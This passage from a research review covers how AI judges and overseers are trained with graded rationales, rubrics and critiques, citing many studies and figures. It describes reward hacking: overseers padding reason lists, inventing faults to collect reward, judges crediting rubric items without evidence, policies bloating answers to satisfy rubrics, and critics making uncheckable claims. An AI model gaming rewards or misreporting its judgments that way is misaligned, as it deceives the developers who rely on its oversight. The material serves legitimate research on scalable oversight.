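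Adding the rewards can still work if the check on the reasons is good. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues add a reward for the verdict to a reward for the judgments on single criteria. A separate model, the probe, provides the second reward. It sees one criterion at a time and never sees the overseer's verdict. An overseer that declares its favourite the winner on every criterion loses credit wherever the probe disagrees. With this sum and some guidance from reference rubrics, verdict accuracy reached 76.7%, compared with 74.9% for verdict-only reward. Without the probe, accuracy on single criteria fell back to 56.5%, below its starting level. Chen and colleagues didn't test multiplying the two rewards, so it's unclear from the two studies which design is better in general.

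Multiplying the verdict score by the reason score also has a drawback. On a hard case where no sampled judgment gives a reason from the reference list, right and wrong verdicts all earn zero, so the overseer learns nothing about the verdict. Multiplying helps on easy cases where every sampled judgment reaches the right verdict, because judgments with good reasons can still score higher than those without. With a verdict-only reward, they would all score the same and the overseer would learn nothing.

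An overseer can also game the reward for reasons. Average precision never falls when the overseer adds useless reasons at the end of its list, so it can keep guessing without penalty. *RightDiff* prevents this with a budget. If the reference has five items, only the overseer's first five claims count. In an ablation on the eight-billion-parameter model, removing the budget raised the average number of differences the overseer listed from 3.3 to 8.1 per case. Removing one-to-one matching in the same ablation let vague statements match several reference items at once, and spurious correctness rose from 5.1% to 9.4%.

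Does better reasoning also lead to better verdicts? In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the joint reward beat the verdict-only reward by a wide margin on JudgeBench:

| Model | RM-Bench: verdict only | RM-Bench: both | JudgeBench: verdict only | JudgeBench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Lai and colleagues found smaller gains on HelpSteer3, where their joint reward improved accuracy over verdict-only reward by 0.2 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. The choice of test may explain this better than their coarser reward, which gives a judgment 1 if its verdict is right and another model accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. HelpSteer3 labels record people's preferences, which are noisy and which all the judges in the study predicted about equally well, while JudgeBench requires a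 judge to find an error.

### Seven reward models and a correlation

If a judge's sound reasons matter for training other models, they should predict how well a policy trained against that judge performs. Lai and colleagues tested this with a fidelity score, the share of all cases in which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right. After verdict-only training, their larger model gave the right verdict in 75.5% of HelpSteer3 cases, but 46.9% of those correct verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity score was 0.755 × (1 − 0.469) = 40.1%. They then trained a policy against each of several reward models and averaged each policy's results on a range of tasks. This average had a correlation of 0.95 with the reward model's fidelity score and 0.37 with its verdict accuracy.

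These correlations rest on only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence. It had ordinary accuracy (74.7%) but the highest spurious correctness in the study (59.0%), and the policy trained against it got much worse. The published results for the other six models give a correlation of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, but six models are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

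Two comparisons among the six also run against the trend. Verdict-only training lowered the larger judge's fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained against it averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained against the original judge. The same training slightly raised the smaller judge's fidelity, but the policy did slightly worse. These differences may be noise. At both sizes, the judge rewarded for verdict and reasons produced the best policy, which is better evidence for the method than the correlation is. The collapse with RRM-32B suggests that training against a judge with unsound reasons is risky, but one case isn't enough to generalize from.

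### Valid reasons that aren't in the reference

The most serious objection is that a reference rationale is only one way to justify a verdict. Suppose an annotator prefers one program to another because it handles empty input, and the overseer prefers it because the other program has a security hole. Both reasons may be sound, but the overseer gets no credit for its own. Sun and colleagues add that an overseer can also get credit for a rationale that resembles the reference but rests on false claims.

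Lai and colleagues accept the point in principle but argue that it matters little in practice. If most verdicts had many good but different reasons, strong models would often give reasons that don't match the reference. But GPT-5 with thinking enabled had a spurious correctness of only 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 3.4% on RewardBench 2, which suggests that strong models agree on what decides most cases.

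This is a reasonable reply, but part of the evidence for it is circular. Gemini-3-Pro wrote or compiled the reference rationales and also judged whether other models' reasons matched them. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three test sets (5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6%), as one would expect if it recognised its own way of arguing. On two of the sets, it wrote the references after seeing the label, so they defend the verdict but may not reflect why people reached it. A check against human annotators gave an F1 of 0.90, but it covered 53 cases from one model, and the annotators used the same references.

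In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro recover only about 40% of the human reasons. This does not contradict the results of Lai and colleagues, who tested whether a judge found the decisive factor, not whether it found every item on a list. Two careful readers could easily agree on the decisive factor and differ on the rest, so the objection applies more strongly to a full checklist.

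The checklist researchers respond with evidence that their measure is stable. Two matching models gave almost identical scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on creative writing with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). But this stability doesn't show that an unmatched reason is bad. The creative-writing set also excludes cases on which its annotators disagreed, leaving only 207 of the original 350. The excluded cases are probably the ones where people had different good reasons.

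The objection matters more if developers want the overseer to judge work that people can't easily check, because its most valuable reasons will then be the ones that no annotator thought of, and those receive no reward. A penalty for unusual reasons does little harm if the overseer's purpose is to predict what annotators care about.

### Checking whether a reported fault exists

A different approach is to check the overseer's reasons against the work itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did this for mathematical proofs. Their verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one that fails. In the first version, its reward depended on how close this score s′ was to an expert's score s:

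R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier could exploit this on flawed proofs. If an expert had given a proof 0.5, the verifier could also give it 0.5, invent a fault, and still receive the full reward. An invented fault would mislead an author trying to repair the proof or a model in training.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier on these grades. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. Its own grade, R_meta, then multiplies the verifier's reward:

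R = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout. An invented fault that gets a meta-grade of 0 now costs the verifier everything, even if its score for the proof is exactly right.

The verifier gave better reasons for its scores, with the average quality of its analyses rising from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier both rewarded the analyses and measured their quality, so some of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

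This method needs no reference rationale, and correctly reporting an unexpected fault can earn full credit. Shao and colleagues also argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. They therefore labeled new proofs by sampling many analyses of each proof and keeping the faults that most meta-verifications confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labels.

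The meta-verifier mainly catches errors the verifier invents, not ones it misses. If a proof has two fatal errors and the verifier reports only one, the reported error is real and justifies the score of 0. The omission matters little for a proof, since one fatal error is enough to reject it. But in a comparison between two essays, leaving out half the considerations could change the result.

### Judging a rationale as an argument

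DeCert, a method from Sun and colleagues, extends the idea to general comparisons. It treats the rationale as an argument that should establish the verdict, and scores it on three qualities.

- **Soundness.** A language model checks each claim against the answers. A conclusion can't be more reliable than the weakest claim it depends on, and one false claim can bring the whole score to zero.
- **Coverage.** A second model lists up to six issues that should affect the decision, with a weight for each, without seeing the rationale. Coverage is the weighted share of these issues that the rationale addresses with valid claims.
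- **Decision support.** This measures whether the rationale's findings would still favour the verdict if everything it left open went against it.

The third score is (1 + m) / 2, where m is the weighted total of the values given to each criterion. Each value ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the criterion fully supports the chosen answer. A criterion that the rationale doesn't discuss counts as −1.

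For the two bridge summaries, the weights could be 0.6 for correct dates, 0.2 for the cause of the closure and 0.2 for the length of repairs. In one rationale for A, the only point is that A has the right date. Its total is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, for a score of 0.6. A second rationale also includes the points that both summaries give the cause and that B is better on repairs. Its total is 0.6 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.4, for a score of 0.7. Including B's advantage on repairs did not lower the score, because omitting it would have counted the same, which makes this scoring a good way to discourage one-sided praise.

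The three scores are combined with a geometric mean, so a high score on one quality can't make up for a zero on another:

Q = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3).

Suppose the second model lists the wrong date with a weight of 3 and the missing repair time with a weight of 1. The shorter rationale then has a coverage of 0.75 and an overall score of (1 × 0.75 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.77. The longer one scores (1 × 1 × 0.7)^(1/3) = 0.89. A rationale for choosing A on the grounds that it gives the length of the repairs scores 0 because that claim is false.

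Sun and colleagues used these scores to choose training pairs for DPO. They sampled eight judgments of each case, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts were right and some wrong, they paired the best judgment with the worst, always ranking a right verdict above a wrong one. If all eight were right, they paired the judgments with the highest and lowest Q, as long as the gap exceeded 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs were of the second kind, which verdict-only supervision can't produce.

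One such pair concerns how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B makes a conversion error, dividing where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Both judgments prefer A. The judgment that identifies the error scores 0.98, while the one that accepts five minutes as correct and prefers A mostly for its presentation scores 0.49.

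To test the scoring, the researchers planted flaws in 2,000 judgments and counted how often each score fell noticeably.

| Planted flaw | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Each score mainly detects the flaw it was designed for, which is a good reason to use all three. Omissions are the hardest to detect. The method also penalizes some valid reasons. The combined score fell in 16.5% of cases after the researchers added a true advantage of the losing answer, and in 20.5% after they added true but irrelevant details.

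It also still depends partly on a reference. The coverage score uses a model's list of the issues that matter, and these lists match human judgment poorly. On 500 cases with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the lists for training, recovered 29% of the issues that people identified, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. The larger GPT-4o recovered hardly any more. Some of the unmatched issues may be valid, as the objection to references would predict, but an overseer that raises a valid issue missing from the model's list still earns no coverage for it.

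### What the DeCert comparisons isolate

DeCert improved both verdicts and reasons, but only some of its experiments include an overseer trained on verdicts alone. The comparison of verdict accuracy includes one, which Sun and colleagues made by training the same models on data from the same source, selected only by whether the verdict was right.

| Model and test set | Verdict-only selection | DeCert |
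|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The JudgeBench figures count a case only if the judge is right in both orders.

A second comparison adds the all-correct pairs to verdict-only training. On RM-Bench, the share of cases that the Llama model judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%. The study attributes the gain to the added pairs, but 52.9% is also the score of the complete method, which also uses the quality of the reasons to help choose the other pairs. The gain may therefore not come from the all-correct pairs alone.

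On the human checklists from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, average precision was 0.206 for the base model, 0.262 after training with the all-correct pairs and 0.221 after training without them. The version trained without those pairs appears to have still used the quality scores to choose its remaining pairs, so it doesn't show how verdict-only training would have affected the reasons. DeCert used no human reasons in training, yet its overseer's reasons came closer to them. This matters to the debate about references because it suggests that checking an argument for soundness rewards some of the same things as comparing it with a person's reasons.

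In the most interesting test, the researchers made a small change to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, and checked whether the rationale changed with it. In the bridge example, they might correct B's date to 9 May. A judge that reads the summaries should then drop its criticism of the date, while one that repeats a stock criticism will keep it. After DeCert training, the Llama model updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. For Qwen, the share of updated assessments rose from 87.2% to 93.4%.

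This is a better test than matching a reference, because an overseer can't pass it by reciting plausible reasons. But it compares the trained overseer only with the untrained one, so some of the gain might have come from training on any decent judgments. This is a particular concern for Llama, because most of the candidate judgments in its training data came from Qwen3-8B, which updated its assessment in 87.2% of cases before any training. Llama's 88.9% after training is only slightly higher, so much of its improvement could be ordinary distillation from a better judge. Qwen's smaller gain is harder to explain that way, although it too learned partly from GPT-4o. Training a version on the same candidate judgments, selected by verdict alone, would show how much of the gain came from rewarding sound reasons.

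A rationale that changes with the evidence may still not be the reason for the verdict. An overseer could choose a response by its length, then write an accurate justification that fits the current evidence. Sun and colleagues say their tests don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

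## Rubrics as supervision

An overseer that learns from graded reasons still has to infer what its graders care about from individual cases, whereas a rubric states it. An overseer can read a rubric alongside the work it judges, or learn to write criteria before judging. A judge can also mark each rubric item separately, and a program then adds up the marks, usually to produce a reward for a policy. These uses teach different things, so evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

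### What a total leaves out

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula for adding up the items. For an answer y to a question x, let cⱼ be 1 if the answer satisfies item j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the item's weight. The score is

r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ.

Dividing by the sum of the weights makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics.

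Suppose two raters mark a third summary of the bridge report: "The city closed the bridge to lorries in early May after a fault in the cables. Repairs will take over a month."

| Item | Weight | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date matches the report | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The cause of the closure appears | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The length of the repairs appears | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

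Two raters can give the same rubric score while disagreeing on every item. For example, Rater 1 accepts "early May" but requires the words "corrosion" and "six weeks", while Rater 2 requires exact dates but is lenient about the rest. With yes-or-no items, raters who disagree on every item can have equal scores only at exactly 0.5, but partial disagreements can cancel out at many other scores. An overseer trained only on the total score therefore learns little more than it would from a bare verdict. To learn the items, it needs a training signal for each one, like the one the probe provided in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

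Model judges disagree on rubric items fairly often. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same 2,793 items and agreed on 78.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. The marks were least dependable for the strongest of the three systems under review, where kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.65 for the weakest.

### Overseers that read a rubric

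*Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early open model of this kind, also called Prometheus. Its training data came from GPT-4, which expanded 50 handwritten rubrics into 1,000, then wrote 20,000 instructions to suit them and 100,000 responses, each with feedback and a score from 1 to 5. The model reads an instruction, a response, a rubric that describes what earns each score, and a reference answer worth 5, then writes feedback followed by a score. On 45 rubrics, the 13-billion-parameter version's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, about the same as GPT-4's (0.882).

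The researchers also trained smaller versions with one component missing. The table gives each version's correlation with scores from GPT-4. Vicuna Bench is a set of 80 general questions for which the researchers wrote rubrics by hand.

| Prometheus 7B | Rubrics seen in training | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
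| Without written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the rubric barely lowered the overseer's performance on rubrics it had trained on, probably because GPT-4 had written each instruction to fit its rubric, so the instruction already revealed the criterion. The drop was larger on new rubrics, and on Vicuna Bench it was almost as large as the drop from removing the reference answer. The reference answer helps because the overseer no longer has to solve the task itself. Written feedback made a large difference on data similar to the training data but only a small one on Vicuna Bench.

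The variety of rubrics also seems to matter. A version trained on only 12 broad rubrics scored 0.454 on the new rubrics, no better than the untrained model. It did beat Prometheus on the data set its rubrics came from (0.517 against 0.467), so an overseer with one fixed task may not need varied rubrics.

A more recent model takes its criteria as a short written principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to rank lists of answers by 150 such principles, and tested it on 50 others. It ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the untrained model and 67.4% for a version trained and tested without the principles. That last version couldn't reliably find the right ranking, because the ranking depended on a principle it wasn't given. The ablation therefore shows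 that the full model uses the text, but not that written principles improve judgment where everyone already agrees on the criteria.

RM-Bench is more informative about shortcuts. Given a principle that put factual accuracy before style and length, the trained model scored 89.4% on the easy cases and 84.4% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer looks better. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model, fell from 89.3% to 52.6%. But the untrained Qwen3-8B fell only from 76.4% to 74.4%, so training mostly improved accuracy, and the resistance to style was largely there already. The wording of the principle also affected accuracy, and clear priorities and structured rules worked best.

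An overseer trained with rubrics learns to take its criteria as input, so developers can change them without retraining it. Rationales don't teach this, because each one shows how some criteria apply to one case, and training builds those criteria into the model. If the city decided that drivers need the repair time more than the exact closure date, someone could swap two weights in the bridge rubric and get new judgments the same day, whereas an overseer trained on rationales about dates would keep favouring dates.

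### Reading a policy or inferring it from cases

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways to apply a written policy in content moderation. Developers of a traditional safety classifier label thousands of examples according to the policy, but the classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, and developers must retrain it when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read the policy and the content together, and reason in writing before they classify the content. They follow an approach OpenAI developed for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

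OpenAI's technical report on these models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), compares models given several policies at once. A model gets credit for a text only if it classifies the text correctly under every policy.

| Model | Texts classified correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
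| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |

These figures look worse than they are, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would be right on all five only 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a public test with a single short policy, the two safeguard models had F1 scores of about 79% to 80%, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81%.

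Training evidently makes a model better at applying a written policy. But every model in the table reads the policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether reading a policy works better than inferring it from labels. All OpenAI reports on that question is that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Labels therefore remain a sensible choice when the rule is stable and examples are plentiful. Classifiers trained on them also take less compute to run. Safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute in some recent launches, and the company runs small classifiers first to decide which content needs it. A written policy also doesn't guarantee that the model's reasoning follows it. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

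### Overseers that write their own criteria

The overseer can write the rubric itself. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges that first decide whether a question is a chat or a reasoning task. For chat, the judge writes weighted criteria, justifies them, and compares the two answers on each. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before comparing the answers. The reward in reinforcement learning is 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one, so nobody grades the criteria.

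The researchers added the components one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested each version on RewardBench.

| Version | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on verdicts | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| The same, with written rubrics | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| The same, with sorting of tasks | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
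| The same, after imitating stronger models' judgments | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Writing rubrics added 0.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning on verdicts. The gain from rubrics is in chat and safety, where criteria are most open to dispute, but it is small enough that it might not appear in a second training run.

One of the study's examples shows that a judge can misapply sensible criteria. Asked to compare two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a judge trained without imitation praised the longer, tidier list. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and correctly preferred the other list, partly because the longer one included vision loss, which RM-R1 called untypical of the disease. That reason was false, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a known complication.

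*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect at DeepSeek. Its 27-billion-parameter model writes principles for each question, then critiques each answer, then scores it from 1 to 10. The model averaged 69.9% across several test sets with the principles and 67.5% without them. The gap was about the same when the model judged each case eight times and added up the scores (70.6% against 68.0%).

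Prompting models to write principles without training them to do so was less useful. GPT-4o's accuracy on hard chat questions went from 76.1% to 75.9%, though the weaker Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. With principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict, the two models reached 77.8% and 68.0%. Those principles were selected using the answers to the test questions, so the result shows that better principles exist but not that a judge could find them unaided. The study's meta reward model is a more practical remedy. It is a separate scorer trained to predict which sets of principles and critiques lead to correct scores. Using it to keep only the better half of 32 attempts raised the average from 71.0% to 72.8%.

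### Adding up the items as a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses rubrics to train a policy, while the judge that applies them, GPT-4o-mini, is not trained. For each medical or scientific question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 rubric items. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the items include the correct formula, a recommended dose of about 150 mEq over four hours, and an explanation of why doctors correct the imbalance only partially at first. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using as the reward either the weighted sum of the item marks or a single score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave after reading the whole rubric.

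The single score worked better. On HealthBench, a medical test that physicians wrote rubrics for, the policies compared as follows.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

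Most of the improvement over the bare judge came from showing the judge a reference answer, which fits the ablation in *Prometheus*. The rubric added about four points. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also scored the finished policies, so some of the gain could come from answers that appeal to it in particular. The gain on a multiple-choice science test was smaller but doesn't have that problem. Rubrics also made judges of every size agree more with answers that medical practitioners had approved, though better agreement doesn't stop a policy from gaming the reward.

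### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A rubric can reward only what it lists. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones and found that the model-written ones omit much of what people consider important. The best method, which started from broad criteria that people had curated, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. In one case, a user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a MongoDB query. The human rubric required the answer to state that this isn't feasible. The model-written rubric checked for particular libraries and for completeness, so it favoured an answer that misleadingly claimed to be complete over an honest one with working code.

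More accurate grading doesn't fix this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a strong judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most rubric items rewarded answers for including something, and the easiest way to satisfy such items is to add material.

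Of the remedies, writing the rubric from a reference answer has the most clearly measured effect, about four points in the table above. Other methods look for gaps in the rubric directly. *Rubricon* (2026) generates an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, has a reviewer list what is still missing, and adds the valid omissions as new items. It rejects omissions that matter only to one way of solving the problem, which addresses the earlier objection that using a reference can penalise sound alternatives. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds items during training by comparing pairs of answers. Some of the new items penalised excessive detail and long lists, the kind of fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

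### Generic items

Developers could avoid writing thousands of rubrics by using one list for every question, with items such as "the response is concise". Gunjal and colleagues tried this, and the policy did worse than with rubrics written for each question. They think this happened because a generic list misses the requirements and common mistakes specific to a question. The generic list also weighted all its items equally, but that probably didn't cause the drop, since removing the weights from question-specific rubrics did no harm in a separate ablation. The remedy they tested is to write rubrics for each question, which means relying on a language model to write most of them.

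### Ticks without evidence

Even a well-written rubric item does no good if the judge is too quick to mark it as met. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule differs by region. One item required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the item as met.

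To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for an item and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. As a control, they deleted general remarks and kept the required content, and GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. With the required content removed, the rate of credit was therefore only 11 points lower than in the control for GPT-4o-mini and 25 points lower for GPT-5.4-mini.

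Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited rubric items by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36.0%, the item had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, but the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. During medical training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited items that three frontier models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%, so a better judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

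*MetaRubric* changes the scoring instead. The judge gives each item three marks: whether the answer satisfies the item, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The item earns only the lowest of the three:

ρ = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

Under the minimum rule, an answer with a satisfaction mark of 1 but a coverage mark of 0 now earns nothing. The complete method's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, was 6 to 20 points higher than that of training with a fixed judge and rubric. But the method also revises the rubric and separately checks that a small model can recover the key facts from the answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the minimum rule. The rule still depends on the judge to notice missing content.

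### Arbitrary weights

Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. These numbers have no obvious justification, and DeCert's weights are no better justified, because a language model supplies them.

Equal weights can be worse, as an example in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows. If correctness, a heading and a friendly closing count equally, an answer that names the wrong capital of France but includes the other two scores 2/3, while a plain "Paris" scores 1/3. With the hand-set weights, "Paris" scores higher, 1.0 to 0.6. But if the rubric had four optional items instead of two, the wrong answer would score higher, 1.2 to 1.0. Making correctness a condition for any credit, as Yu and colleagues do with essential items in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*,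 avoids this problem however many optional items there are.

Experts don't reliably weight rubric items correctly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each item was. The correlation averaged only 0.195 and was negative in ten rubrics.

How much the weights matter depends on the task. In Gunjal's ablation, a policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench when trained without the importance labels and 37.2% with them. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) scored reasoning on confidence, relevance and coherence, and searched for the best weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the highest-scoring attempt gave a correct answer 78.57% of the time with tuned weights, 77.45% with equal weights and 78.55% with coherence alone. Weights can change how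 two answers rank only when each is better on some items, which may be uncommon among attempts by the same model.

Fitting the weights to human preferences helped more clearly in *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops. On held-out preferences, the rubric agreed with people 85.2% of the time when all tasks shared one set of weights and 89.0% when each task had its own. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) argues that weights should also reflect how reliably a judge can score each item, since a length limit is easier to check than tone.

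Learning a rubric's weights from preferences brings back the bare labels that the rubric was meant to improve on. If annotators favour long answers, the fitted weights will be higher for items that long answers satisfy. But there are only a few weights, so a person can read them and notice when thoroughness counts for more than accuracy.

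## Free-form critiques as supervision

A critic writing free-form critiques looks for whatever is wrong with the work, so it can catch faults that nobody thought to list in a rubric. Developers can grade a critique in more ways than a rationale, because a critique doesn't have to support a verdict. They can compare it with a critique that a person wrote, ask people to rate it, see whether it helps someone fix the work, or check whether the fault it names exists. The critic learns different things from each method, but under any of them it can do well without finding a real fault.

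### Imitating human critiques

The simplest method is imitation. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models at OpenAI on human-written critiques of short summaries. Labelers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone, though some of the extra flaws were nitpicks. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, labelers who saw critiques also found the intended flaw 50% more often.

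Imitation rewards text that a person would plausibly have written, whether or not it is true of the summary. Saunders and colleagues also made the model produce a critique every time, even when the summary had no flaws. To reduce these problems, they trained the same model to answer two yes-or-no questions: whether an answer has a flaw, and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. The first answer can be used to decide whether to request a critique, and the second to filter out bad ones. But the model learns both judgments from human labels, and they warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

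The study is best known for measuring a gap between recognising a flaw and stating it. The researchers chose between two answers to each question in two ways. In the first, the model picked the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued both answers, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the answer with the less serious critique won. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out.

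The first method picked better summaries, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The gap was also positive for 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, but negative for six-digit addition and for RACE, a reading test. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries are often flawed, which helps it choose between summaries but doesn't give it a specific fault to name. A positive gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is withholding a fault it could name. These were 2022 models trained only by imitation, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current critics.

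A reward model can use both kinds of knowledge if it writes a critique and then scores the answer with a value head. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. On RewardBench, these models outperformed ordinary reward models by 4.65 points with an 8-billion-parameter base and 5.84 points with a 70-billion-parameter base.

Other developers have used critiques from a separate model. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques from various models to the preference data for a LLaMA-7B reward model. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised all five of the reward model's reported scores, but critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered three. A larger reward model, built on Command-35B, improved on four of the five scores even with the weak critiques, perhaps because it was better at ignoring bad ones.

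### Human ratings and invented bugs

OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT on human ratings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI made those ratings more reliable. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT against that reward model.

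A critic can earn a good rating without finding a fault by making an obscure claim that the rater can't check. The inserted bugs address this problem because a rater who knows of one real bug can at least see whether the critique mentions it. Raters agreed more when they had a bug description. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, although GPT-4 did the rating in that comparison.

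Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

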